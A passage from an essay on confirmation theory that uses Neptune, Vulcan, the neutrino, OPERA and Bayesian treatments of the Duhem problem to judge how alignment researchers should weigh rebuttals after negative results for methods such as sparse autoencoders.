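where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the size and elongation of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew all of these already, so Einstein had nothing to adjust, and the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century. His draft theory of 1913 had given only 18, according to Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. He presented the correct result on 18 November 1915. As *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes, his method of calculation was virtually the same both times. He had changed the equations of the theory.

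The same astronomer made the same move with Neptune and Vulcan, so the form of a rebuttal does not show its worth. The psychologist Samuel Gershman argues in *How to never be wrong* (2018) that a good rescue differs from a bad one in how likely it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the evidence. Vulcan was somewhat less likely from the start, because observers would probably have seen such a planet during solar eclipses. But it was testable, and by Lakatos's standard it was theoretically progressive in 1859, just as Neptune had been.

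The Neptune and Vulcan cases differed in their outcome, and then in how Vulcan's defenders behaved. At first the defenders replied to each failure with a new orbit and new dates, as Lakatos's Newtonian does, but none of the new predictions succeeded. Later they sometimes replied without predicting what anyone should see, for example by proposing asteroids arranged so as to escape the camera. They could instead have kept Newton's theory and listed Mercury's orbit as unexplained.

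An SAE proponent would repeat this pattern by saying that the method needs more features, then a different layer, then a newer design. Each suggestion may be sensible, but to avoid the pattern the proponent would have to say in advance which variations are worth trying, how small an improvement the tests could detect, and what they will conclude if none helps. Campbell could end the search for Vulcan because he knew how faint an object his cameras would have detected.

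### The neutrino: a cause that explains other things before anyone can detect it

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus throws out an electron and becomes a different nucleus. If nothing else came out, electrons from one kind of nucleus should all have the same energy. James Chadwick found in 1914 that they have every energy up to a maximum. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the total heat from a radioactive source and found that it did not include the missing energy, which ruled out the explanation that the electrons started with equal energy and lost some on the way out. Niels Bohr was prepared to say that energy is conserved only on average. In a letter of 4 December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested as a "desperate remedy" that a light particle with no electric charge carries away the missing energy.

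This looked like a poor rescue. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that such a particle could cross an enormous thickness of solid matter without hitting anything, and they concluded that there was no practical way to observe it. But Enrico Fermi had by then built a theory around the particle, now called the neutrino, that predicted how many electrons should come out at each energy:

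$$N(E)\propto F(E)\,p\,E\,(E_0-E)^2$$

Here $E$ and $p$ are the electron's energy and momentum, $E_0$ is the maximum energy, and $F(E)$ corrects for the electric pull of the nucleus. The theory also related a decay's energy to its rate. Bohr's alternative gave no reason for a sharp maximum. For some years a modified formula seemed to fit the early data better, until experimenters used thinner radioactive sources that slowed the electrons less.

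Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the neutrino in 1956, next to a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. When an antineutrino (the kind of neutrino that reactors produce) hits a proton, it makes a positron and a neutron, which give two flashes of light a few millionths of a second apart. The pairs of flashes came more often when the reactor was running.

Fermi's theory therefore gave physicists good reason to believe in the neutrino well before 1956, which Pauli's letter alone would not have done. Suppose the team with the unreliable lie detector replies that models represent rehearsed and improvised lies differently, and that no current tool can tell the two representations apart. The team would have to say which other results this explains (for example, which existing detectors should fail on which lies, and by how much) and where a rival explanation predicts something else. It should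 also describe the tool that would settle the question. If the second representation explains only the detector's failure, the team is in the same position as Pauli in 1930 and should claim no more than he did.

### OPERA: a fault that others can reproduce

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos were travelling faster than light. The neutrinos went 730 km through the earth, from CERN near Geneva to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. The collaboration had looked for a mistake for months, and it asked other physicists to help. In November it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which ruled out one suspected error, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early.

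Most physicists assumed, with good reason, that there was a mistake somewhere. In 1987, neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away had reached the earth within hours of its light. If they had been faster than light by the same proportion as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But this assumption did not identify anything to check, and someone who believed the result could answer that OPERA's neutrinos had about a thousand times more energy.

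In February 2012 the OPERA collaboration reported a badly connected fibre-optic cable between a GPS receiver and the experiment's main clock. It delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. A second fault, in the clock itself, made them look about 15 nanoseconds late, so together the faults almost exactly explained the 60-nanosecond lead that OPERA had seen. The collaboration could measure the delay with the connector loose and with it tight. Cosmic-ray particles that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector independently showed that the two detectors' clocks had been about 73 nanoseconds out of step from 2008 to the end of 2011. In May 2012 OPERA and three other experiments timed new neutrinos and found no sign that they were faster than light.

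Many rebuttals that blame the implementation could meet this standard. The proponent has to name the fault, state the direction and size of its effect, and let others test the result with and without it. The DeepMind team came close when it retrained its SAEs on chat data, since anyone can compare the two versions. But the further training closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe, and the rest still needs an explanation. OPERA's two faults, by contrast, accounted for nearly all of its discrepancy.

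### How far does the analogy hold?

Le Verrier could calculate Neptune's position from the errors in Uranus's predicted orbit because Newton's law gives the exact pull of any mass at any distance. Alignment has no comparable law, so a proponent usually can't calculate the hidden cause from the size of the failure and has to predict a direction, a ranking or a rough amount instead. The DeepMind team, for example, could predict only that one probe would beat another, not by how much. Such predictions are more likely to come true by luck, so one success is weaker evidence than Galle's observation of Neptune.

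Exact laws also helped astronomers recognise a failure. In 1845 Le Verrier predicted when Mercury would begin to cross the sun's disc. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, gives Le Verrier's error as 18 seconds, against 77 for the Berlin tables, and treats this as a triumph. According to Sheehan and Misch, Le Verrier was so dissatisfied with an error of this size that he stopped the printing of his tables. Few people in alignment could say whether a shortfall of 0.01 in AUROC counts against the central idea or is an accident of the dataset.

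The difference in track record between Newton's theory and an alignment agenda is even more important. By 1846 Newton's theory had more than a century of successes, among them the return of Halley's comet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as one of Lakatos's key examples. This record made it reasonable to blame an unseen planet before blaming the law, both in 1846 and in 1859, although the second time there was no such planet. An alignment agenda that is a few years old has not earned the same trust, so its defenders need more than the example of the Newtonians, who were right not to give up over Uranus.

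Neptune is also unusual. Batygin and colleagues call it the only planet in the solar system successfully discovered from unexplained motions. They list many failed predictions besides Vulcan and Planet X, including seven planets that W. H. Pickering predicted between 1909 and 1932. Their own Planet Nine was still a hypothesis when they wrote. Nobody has made a similar count for alignment rebuttals, so we don't know how often they succeed as the Neptune prediction did.

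Alignment researchers can usually test a rebuttal sooner than astronomers could. Astronomers looking for Vulcan had a few minutes of darkness at each eclipse, and clouds spoiled some of those. Alignment researchers can often retrain an SAE or change a dataset within days, as the OPERA team could tighten a connector, so they have less excuse for leaving a rebuttal untested. But developers keep replacing the models that researchers study, whereas Mercury's orbit was the same problem in 1908 as in 1859. A proponent can therefore always say that the method will work on the next model. That reply is testable only if the proponent says which model, or what size of model, would be enough.

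## Why should a prediction count for more than an explanation after the fact?

Einstein explained Mercury's extra motion in 1915, more than fifty years after Le Verrier found it, and physicists still count the explanation among the best evidence for general relativity. But Lakatos wanted a repaired theory to predict something new, and most people find a prediction more impressive than an explanation after the fact. The difference matters for rebuttals because a proponent who answers a negative result has usually seen much of the relevant evidence already.

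Accommodation means fitting a theory to evidence that is already known. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. Mayo (2014) distinguishes three senses in which evidence can be new: nobody knew it yet, no available rival predicted it, or the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers already knew about Mercury's extra motion, but on the usual account Einstein did not use it to build general relativity, so it was new in the third sense.

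### Mill and Keynes against Whewell

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists. A theory fits a result equally well whether the theory or the result came first.

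In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people believe in it because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some other reason to think it true, whereas a theory made to fit the data may have nothing else in its favour. Keynes thought this other reason made the difference, so a theory that was only a guess gets no extra support from having come before the data.

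The philosopher Colin Howson put a similar point in terms of probability. Suppose that a theory $h'$ implies the evidence $e$, while its rival $h$ leaves some number open, and that both are equally probable at first. A researcher uses $e$ to set the open number to $a_0$, and the completed theory $h(a_0)$ now implies $e$ too. But $h(a_0)$ is only one of the versions that $h$ allowed, so before the evidence came in

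$$P(h(a_0)) < P(h) = P(h')$$

Since both theories imply $e$, learning $e$ multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and $h'$ remains more probable. For example, if a method is equally likely to work at any one of twenty layers, the claim that it works at layer 14 has a twentieth of the prior probability of the claim that it works at one of them. In this argument, the timing matters only as a clue to how much the theory left open.

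### The coin-toss predictor

Mill's argument assumes that the result is the only evidence. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, points out that we can also know how someone arrived at the theory, and that this may be evidence too. Suppose one person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads the results back and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second.

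They were judging the method behind the forecast. Let $r$ be the probability, before any tosses, that the forecaster has a perfectly reliable method, and suppose that the only alternative is guessing. After 99 successes, the probability of a reliable method is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\left(\tfrac12\right)^{99}}$$

Even if $r$ is one in a billion, the odds are now more than $10^{20}$ to one in favour of a reliable method. The person who read the results back would have got them right with or without a reliable method, so their success doesn't change $r$.

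Maher's argument only works if we are unsure how reliable a method is, because otherwise we would learn nothing more about its reliability from its successes. It also depends on the pattern in the evidence. The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. We then trust the person who saw them almost as much as the one who predicted them, because anyone who sees the pattern can guess the next toss.

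The number of forecasters also matters. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus recount a version of this objection from the philosopher Eric Barnes, in which the successful forecaster starts to look like a lottery winner once we learn how many others were trying.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who left gaps in his table of elements in 1871 and described three unknown elements that should fill them. Chemists were sceptical until they found the first, gallium. After they found the second, scandium, they expected the third, which turned up in 1886. Mendeleev had started with 62 elements, and Maher argues that two more could not have raised confidence so much unless chemists gave extra weight to successful predictions. But Douglas and Magnus think it is still uncertain how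 much the predictions persuaded chemists and how much the table's neat arrangement of known facts did.

### Evidence the theory did not need

John Worrall argues that timing does not matter. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant way in which it does. In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), Worrall asks whether anyone had to use the evidence to construct the particular version of the theory that implies it. If nobody did, the evidence is "use-novel", however old it is.

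His favourite example of a bad explanation is Philip Gosse's defence of the belief that God created the world in 4004 BC. Gosse proposed that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. This version of creationism implies the fossils we have found only because its defenders added those fossils to the theory after they were found. The general idea of a recent creation gives no indication of which fossils to expect.

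Worrall doesn't conclude that using data is illegitimate. Suppose a nineteenth-century physicist who accepts that light is a wave wants to know the wavelength of sodium light. She shines it through two slits a distance $d$ apart onto a screen a distance $D$ away, and measures the distance $X$ from the central bright fringe to the next. The wavelength is then

$$\lambda=\frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2+D^2}}$$

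If light is a wave, this is excellent evidence for that value of $\lambda$, which Worrall calls conditional support. But it is no evidence that light is a wave, because the physicist would have accepted a different $\lambda$ if $X$ had been different. If she then uses the same $\lambda$ to predict the result of a single-slit experiment, she has nothing left to adjust, so a correct prediction supports the wave theory itself.

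The same applies to a search for the best settings. If a proponent of SAEs tries every layer on a test and finds that layer 12 does best, the result supports using layer 12 if SAEs work on the task at all, but it gives little support to the claim that they work. If layer 12 also wins on a different test, without another search, that claim gains support too.

Alan Musgrave objected that two scientists might reach the same theory by different routes, one using a piece of evidence and the other not, so the evidence would support the theory for only one of them. Worrall answers that we should ask whether building the theory required the evidence, not what anyone had in mind. Copernicus's theory implies that planets will sometimes seem to move backwards, because the earth overtakes them. This follows from the theory's central idea, whether or not Copernicus was thinking of the backward motion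 when he developed it.

An example from Mayo shows that data can strongly support a claim even when the claim was made from them. A teacher calculates the average of her students' test scores. Her claim about the average comes entirely from the scores, yet they prove it. Her calculation was bound to produce *some* number that fitted the scores, but a false claim about the average would not have fitted them. For a rebuttal, the corresponding question is how likely its defender was to find a good fit even if the rebuttal was wrong.

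### What a success shows about the predictor

Readers often can't tell directly whether a defender has bent a theory to fit a result, because they don't know everything the defender tried or how natural the explanation is. Peter Lipton argued that this gives them a reason to care whether the defender committed to a claim before or after seeing the result. Someone explaining a known result is under pressure to make the theory fit, and may "fudge" it without noticing. Someone predicting a result doesn't yet know what the theory would have to be adjusted to fit. For example, chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When some things turned out to gain weight as they burn, defenders suggested that phlogiston has negative weight.

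Roger White compared the theorist to an archer. A hit suggests good aim if the target was there before the shot, but not if somebody painted it around the arrow afterwards. Similarly, a successful prediction is evidence that the way the scientist arrived at the theory tends to produce true theories. White thought this would still hold for someone who knew all the scientific community's evidence, because nobody can fully know how reliable their own ways of judging evidence are.

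Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines a stranger who claims to be psychic and correctly predicts a long list of details about your future. You would start to take even clairvoyance seriously. In Barnes's account, such a success supports the background beliefs that led the predictor to make the forecast. What matters is the evidence they had when they publicly backed the theory, not how they first thought of it. A prediction is also stronger if they backed it more firmly. So a proponent who says the problem might be the data, the layer or the threshold has predicted little about any of them, and deserves only modest credit if one turns out to matter.

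### Fit and adjustable numbers

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) make the most precise case for prediction in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation, or explaining data after the fact, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching accidents in the data as well as the real pattern.

Suppose two quantities are related by a straight line, and someone measures ten points on it with random errors of typical size $\sigma$. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten, enough to pass exactly through all ten points. Its perfect fit is misleading because the curve also fits the errors, which will be different if someone repeats the measurements at the same places.

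| | Straight line | Ninth-degree curve |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers, $k$ | 2 | 10 |
| Average total squared error on the original points | $8\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| Average total squared error on the new points | $12\sigma^2$ | $20\sigma^2$ |

Nobody has the new points when choosing a curve, so Hitchcock and Sober use a rule that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found for estimating how well a model will predict them:

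$$\text{score}(M)=\log P(\text{data}\mid L(M))-k$$

Here $M$ is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, and $L(M)$ is the member of the family that fits the data best. The first term is higher when the fit is better, and the second subtracts one for each adjustable number. If we know $\sigma$, the first term is a constant minus the total squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Without the constant, the line scores $-4-2=-6$ on average and the curve scores $0-10=-10$. The line scores higher although it fits the original points worse. These scores also match the average performance on the new points, since $-12/2=-6$ and $-20/2=-10$.

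Hitchcock and Sober illustrate the consequence with two invented scientists. Penny Predictor forms her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest correctly. Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing all of it. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no such reason for Annie.

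Machine learning researchers guard against overfitting by testing models on data they kept out of training, but this works only if they don't also use the test results to choose the settings. Akaike's rule has a similar weakness, which Douglas and Magnus stress. Someone can fix nine of the ten numbers in the polynomial after looking at the data, then present it as a model with one adjustable number. The formula doesn't account for whether the other nine values were justified. Likewise, a paper that reports one layer, one threshold and one dataset may seem to have had no adjustable settings, even if its author tried many others first.

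### A hundred chances to win

Imagine a defender who answers a negative result by looking for a configuration in which the method beats the baseline. Five layers, four thresholds and five datasets give $5\times4\times5=100$ configurations. Suppose that the method is really no better than the baseline, and that each configuration has a 5% chance of winning by luck. If the defender names one configuration beforehand, the chance of a lucky win is 5%. If the defender may try all 100 and their results are independent, the chance that at least one wins is

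$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%. On average there will be five lucky wins to choose from.

The independence assumption makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Twenty configurations share each layer, neighbouring layers hold much the same information, and all 100 configurations use the same model. Their lucky wins tend to come together, so the chance of getting at least one is lower. If all 100 always won or lost together, that chance would be only 5%. A rough correction is to estimate how many independent tries the search was equivalent to. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely a win is if the method works than if it doesn't, assuming a working method would win 80% of independent tries.

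| Independent tries | Chance of at least one lucky win | How many times likelier a win is if the method works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.01 |

When a success depends on changes made after the fact, we should discount it according to how much freedom the defender had in choosing them. One obvious correction, such as retraining on chat data for a task about chat, deserves only a small discount. A single win at the end of an unlimited search provides almost no support. Mayo makes the same point about a study, described by the statistician Leslie Kish, that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were almost bound to appear by chance.

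The defender can recover most of the lost evidential value by reporting every result. A method that works should win in about 80 of the 100 configurations, while a useless one should win in about five. Overlap between configurations makes this comparison less decisive, but the full set of results is still far more informative than the best result alone. The defender can also test the winning configuration once on fresh data, where one that won by luck has only a 5% chance of winning again. If the defender publicly names the configuration before that test, as preregistration requires, other people can verify that the defender didn't search again on the new data.

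Chemists similarly added a column to Mendeleev's periodic table because argon did not fit anywhere in it. The column could have been a mere patch, but it led to successful predictions of neon and other gases. Douglas and Magnus conclude that accommodations "need to prove themselves with additional predictions".

### When an old result can support a rebuttal

An old result can support a rebuttal almost as well as a new one if the rebuttal implies it and nobody adjusted the rebuttal to fit it. Suppose the imaginary team whose lie detector misses many lies replies that the detector fails on rehearsed lies but works on improvised ones. Suppose also that another group published a set of lies two years ago, with the rehearsed ones labelled. If the team has never run its detector on that set, and most of the lies it misses there are rehearsed, the result supports the reply. The age of the data can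 even help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument that accommodated data are less suspect in one respect, because scientists are less likely to have manipulated them to suit a theory.

The support would be much weaker if the team had noticed the pattern in those same data and then thought of the reply. An outsider may not be able to tell which happened. Douglas and Magnus say it is usually easy to find out whether people knew a fact before a theory appeared, but harder to find out whether the theorist used it. When in doubt, they would assume the theory was fitted to the fact and give the evidence less weight. They also describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, fits her theory to it and then announces the result as a prediction. Most of us think she has cheated, which makes sense only if a real prediction would have given her theory more support.

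Peng and colleagues reply that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody has specified. They proposed this knowing about the published failures of SAEs, so those failures can't also serve as an independent test of it. An older discovery task could serve as one if nobody considered that task when coming up with the reply, and if the task compares SAEs with a good baseline.

### Five "predictions" about general AI

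People can easily call a result a prediction without checking the dates. In 2026 an independent researcher argued on an online forum that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is a degenerating programme. The researcher's main evidence was that people keep changing the definition of AGI to suit whatever current systems can do. The researcher proposed a rival framework, in which current AI can transform what it has learned but cannot originate anything, and marked five of the framework's predictions as "corroborated".

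The five predictions were that companies' AI projects would keep failing however large the models became, that models would stall on really unfamiliar tasks, that training on human approval would not give models well-judged confidence, that definitions of AGI would keep getting weaker, and that AI output would be elaborate but unoriginal. All the evidence in the post predates the post, and most of it dates from 2024 and 2025. The researcher had developed the framework in earlier preprints, but the post does not give their dates or identify which predictions they contained, so it does not establish that any prediction came before its evidence. Some may have, and dated quotations from the preprints would settle the question.

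The post also uses some of its evidence twice. It cites the company failures, the poor scores on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-2 and the changing definitions as reasons for calling the AGI programme degenerating, and then as successes for the rival framework. Its forecast about definitions extends a trend, and it cites that same trend as confirmation, but only later changes could test the forecast. The post also cites a fall in puzzle scores to about 1%, but later models have done far better on the same test.

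The evidence on originality left much room for interpretation. In one cited study, reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas judged the AI's ideas more novel than people's. The researcher still counts the study as support, because the AI's ideas became repetitive when it produced many of them. That may be the right reading, but it would have been more convincing if the researcher had said beforehand that variety was the measure that mattered.

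The post is stronger when it describes results that would count against the framework. One such result is that larger models alone reduce the failure rate of company projects to below about 30%, and the researcher gives this a 5% chance. That is a real forecast, though it has no deadline.

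## How much of the blame should fall on the central idea?

Logic can't divide the blame for a failed prediction between the central idea and the auxiliary hypotheses. "It was probably the tuning" is a judgement of degree, and Bayesians try to make such judgements exact. They treat a probability as the strength of someone's belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and use Bayes's theorem to work out how that belief should change with new evidence. Some of them think this solves the Duhem problem.

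### Four combinations

Let $T$ be the central idea, $H$ an auxiliary hypothesis and $E$ the result researchers observed. $T$ and $H$ together imply that $E$ will not happen. To keep the calculation simple, suppose $T$ and $H$ are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not by itself change anyone's belief in the other.

Each of the two may be true or false, which gives four combinations. We take the prior probability of each combination (its probability before the result), multiply it by the chance of $E$ if that combination is true, and divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The combination in which $T$ and $H$ are both true drops out, because it gave $E$ no chance at all. The total is then

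$$P(E)=P(T)P(\lnot H)P(E\mid T,\lnot H)+P(\lnot T)P(H)P(E\mid \lnot T,H)+P(\lnot T)P(\lnot H)P(E\mid \lnot T,\lnot H)$$

and the new probabilities of $T$ and $H$ are

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(T)P(\lnot H)P(E\mid T,\lnot H)}{P(E)},\qquad P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(\lnot T)P(H)P(E\mid \lnot T,H)}{P(E)}$$

After the failure, the central idea $T$ and the auxiliary hypothesis $H$ cannot both be true. How the blame is divided between them depends heavily on $P(E\mid\lnot T,H)$, the chance of this result if $T$ is false and $H$ is true. The larger it is, the less probable $T$ becomes and the more probable $H$ becomes.

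### The moon's acceleration

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) applies this to an episode from astronomy that comes close to a controlled experiment. Astronomers had found that the moon seemed to be speeding up very gradually. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this acceleration, and scientists regarded the result as a triumph for Newton. John Couch Adams then found a mathematical oversight in Laplace's work. The corrected calculation no longer matched the observations, but scientists treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment.

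They blamed the assumption, which most of them had thought plausible, that nothing was changing the earth's rotation enough to matter. Tides slow that rotation slightly, and because astronomers measured time by it, the slowing would make the moon seem to speed up. Blaming this assumption only after the prediction had failed looks like a face-saving excuse, and Dorling wanted to know whether it was reasonable.

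He guessed that a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century would have given Newton's theory ($T$) a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the earth's rotation ($H$) a prior of 0.6. He also guessed that such an astronomer, supposing Newton to be wrong, would have given a probability of only 2% to rival theories that could explain the acceleration without appealing to the earth's rotation.

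| Newton's theory | Earth's rotation steady enough | Prior | Relative chance of $E$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

Newton's theory goes from 0.9 to 0.897, and the assumption about the earth's rotation from 0.6 to 0.003.

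The 2% has a physical basis. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, so they should not make the moon speed up over the long run. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce an acceleration, but it would be far too large unless gravity moved enormously faster than light. So nearly everyone who rejected Newton would have been just as surprised by the moon's acceleration.

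The chances of $E$ in the table are relative because Dorling cancelled a common factor of 1/20, which he had included in an earlier paper as the chance of getting an acceleration of the right size by accident. This factor changes every product equally, so it doesn't affect the result. The asymmetry would be the same for the rough predictions that alignment researchers usually have to make. But precision matters when a prediction succeeds. If Laplace's calculation had been correct, the same figures, with the 1/20 put back, would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 30.

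Dorling also tried other priors.

| Prior of $T$ | Prior of $H$ | $T$ after the failure | $H$ after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

In the last two rows $H$ starts out more probable than $T$ and still takes most of the blame. Dorling says that when several claims together lead to a false prediction, whether the rivals of each claim predicted the actual result matters far more than which claim was least probable beforehand. He therefore rejects giving up the least probable claim as a general rule, though it is the right choice in a crucial experiment, where the main rival to $T$ predicted $E$. If nearly all the rivals to Newton's theory had implied the acceleration, the original priors would have led to a final probability of 0.78 for Newton's theory and 0.13 for the assumption about the earth's rotation.

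Dorling thinks theories in the social sciences are usually in this worse position, because a plausible rival that predicts the embarrassing result is easy to find. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as most other theories would have predicted, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory. Sigmund Freud inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular position. The parents denied it. Freud could say that they had repressed the memory, but anyone who rejected his theory would have expected honest parents to deny it.

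A failed prediction can even make the theory behind it more probable. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. It found the predicted effect, but the size was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why until relativistic quantum mechanics was developed. Physicists still counted the experiment in the theory's favour, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect so close to the predicted one. Conversely, a result can be suspiciously good. Believers in extrasensory perception describe it as a delicate ability that works well only in ideal conditions, so if someone in a laboratory guessed a thousand cards without a mistake, Dorling would conclude that the person had cheated. Likewise, a lie detector's perfect score on messy data is a reason to check whether the answers have leaked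 into the test.

### What did the sceptics expect?

Alignment disputes can resemble the case of the moon's acceleration or that of Marx's prediction, depending on what the sceptics expected. Suppose a team believes that its method captures the real concepts inside a model ($T$, with prior 0.6) and that it has implemented the method well ($H$, with prior 0.7). If both are true, the method should beat a simple baseline on some task. If the method is badly implemented, it would lose with probability 0.8, whether or not it captures real concepts. The team runs the test, and the method loses ($E$).

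If the sceptics said all along that the method learns superficial patterns and would lose even to a simple baseline, then $P(E\mid\lnot T,H)$ is high, say 0.9. But if they thought superficial patterns were enough to win on this task, the loss surprised them too, and the probability is more like 0.02.

| $T$ | $H$ | Prior | Product if sceptics expected the loss | Product if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
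| True | True | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| False | True | 0.28 | 0.252 | 0.0056 |
| False | False | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.492 | 0.2456 |

If the sceptics expected the loss, $T$ falls from 0.6 to $0.144/0.492\approx0.29$ and $H$ from 0.7 to 0.51. If they did not, $T$ falls only to 0.59 but $H$ falls to 0.02, and almost everyone should conclude that something went wrong with the implementation. The team's confidence and the experiment are the same in both columns, so a reader who knows only those can't tell how much the loss should count against the central idea.

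Real failures are often less clear-cut than this. Smith and colleagues admitted after the DeepMind experiment that even an ideal SAE might not have beaten the linear probe, so their central claim and auxiliary hypotheses did not strictly rule out the loss. If a well-implemented method that captures real concepts would still lose 30% of the time, and the sceptics expected the loss, $T$ falls only to 0.44. A proponent may fairly point this out, but the same concession makes a win less impressive, and it would have been more persuasive before the experiment.

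### A rebuttal that takes a risk

Suppose the sceptics expected the loss, so that $T$ stands at 0.29, and the team now replies that bad tuning was to blame. If the team is right about $T$, the implementation must have been bad, since $T$ and $H$ can't both be true. The team predicts that the method will beat the baseline after retuning. Say the chance of this is 0.7 if $T$ is true, because retuning might not fix everything, and 0.1 if $T$ is false. If the retuned method wins,

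$$P(T\mid\text{win})=\frac{0.29\times0.7}{0.29\times0.7+0.71\times0.1}\approx0.74$$

and if it loses again, $T$ falls to 0.12. The rebuttal by itself changes neither figure. Until someone retunes the method, $T$ stays at 0.29, however plausible the story about tuning may be.

The success raises $T$ so much because the sceptics thought it unlikely. If they had given a win after retuning a 0.6 chance, a win would have raised $T$ only from 0.29 to 0.33. This is why the reply that DeepMind's SAEs needed chat data earned little credit.

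The prediction would also be a weak test of $T$ if the original loss had surprised the sceptics. They would have expected a well-implemented method to win without capturing any real concepts, so they would also expect it to win after retuning. A win would mean that the original loss no longer counted against the method, but it would hardly be evidence for $T$.

A defender who says that a win would strengthen the central idea has to accept that a loss would weaken it. If we weight 0.74 and 0.12 by the chances of a win and a loss, the average is 0.29, the probability we started with. The two always match, whatever the test and the probabilities. As Dorling remarks, nobody can design an experiment that will confirm a theory whatever the result.

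### A shortcut and its limits

These sums need a figure for how likely $E$ was if $T$ is false, and people may have no good way to estimate it. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a formula that does without it. Writing $Q(T)$ for the probability of $T$ after the failure,

$$Q(T)=\frac{P(T)\,\bigl(1-P(H\mid T)\bigr)}{1-P(H\mid T)\,P(T)}$$

Strevens assumed that the result affects $T$ only by refuting the combination of $T$ and $H$. We cross out that combination and scale up the other three in proportion. The alignment example gives

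$$Q(T)=\frac{0.6\times0.3}{1-0.42}=\frac{0.18}{0.58}\approx0.31$$

This is close to 0.29, the full answer when the sceptics expected the loss, because the three remaining combinations then gave $E$ nearly equal chances of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. It is far from 0.59, the full answer when they did not expect it, because the chances were then 0.8, 0.02 and 0.8. For the moon, the formula gives 0.78 instead of 0.897. When $T$ and $H$ are independent, Strevens's formula is the same as Dorling's for a crucial experiment, so using it amounts to assuming that the sceptics predicted every failure.

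Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's assumption is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the Duhem problem. A real result usually carries more information than "$T$ and $H$ are not both true". Strevens thought the exceptions were probably rare, but the moon's acceleration, the Bayesians' favourite example, is one of them. The formula seems most useful as a quick estimate in cases where the critics predicted the failure, and misleading in other cases.

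Strevens also used his approach to distinguish "glorious" rescues of a theory from "desperate" ones. A rescue is glorious when the theory was well supported and the auxiliary hypothesis was doubtful, so most of the blame falls on the auxiliary hypothesis. The search for Neptune is the standard example. A rescue is desperate when the theory was already doubtful and its defenders have to give up something much better supported. If the theory has a probability of 0.3 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.95, the formula lowers the theory's probability to 0.02.

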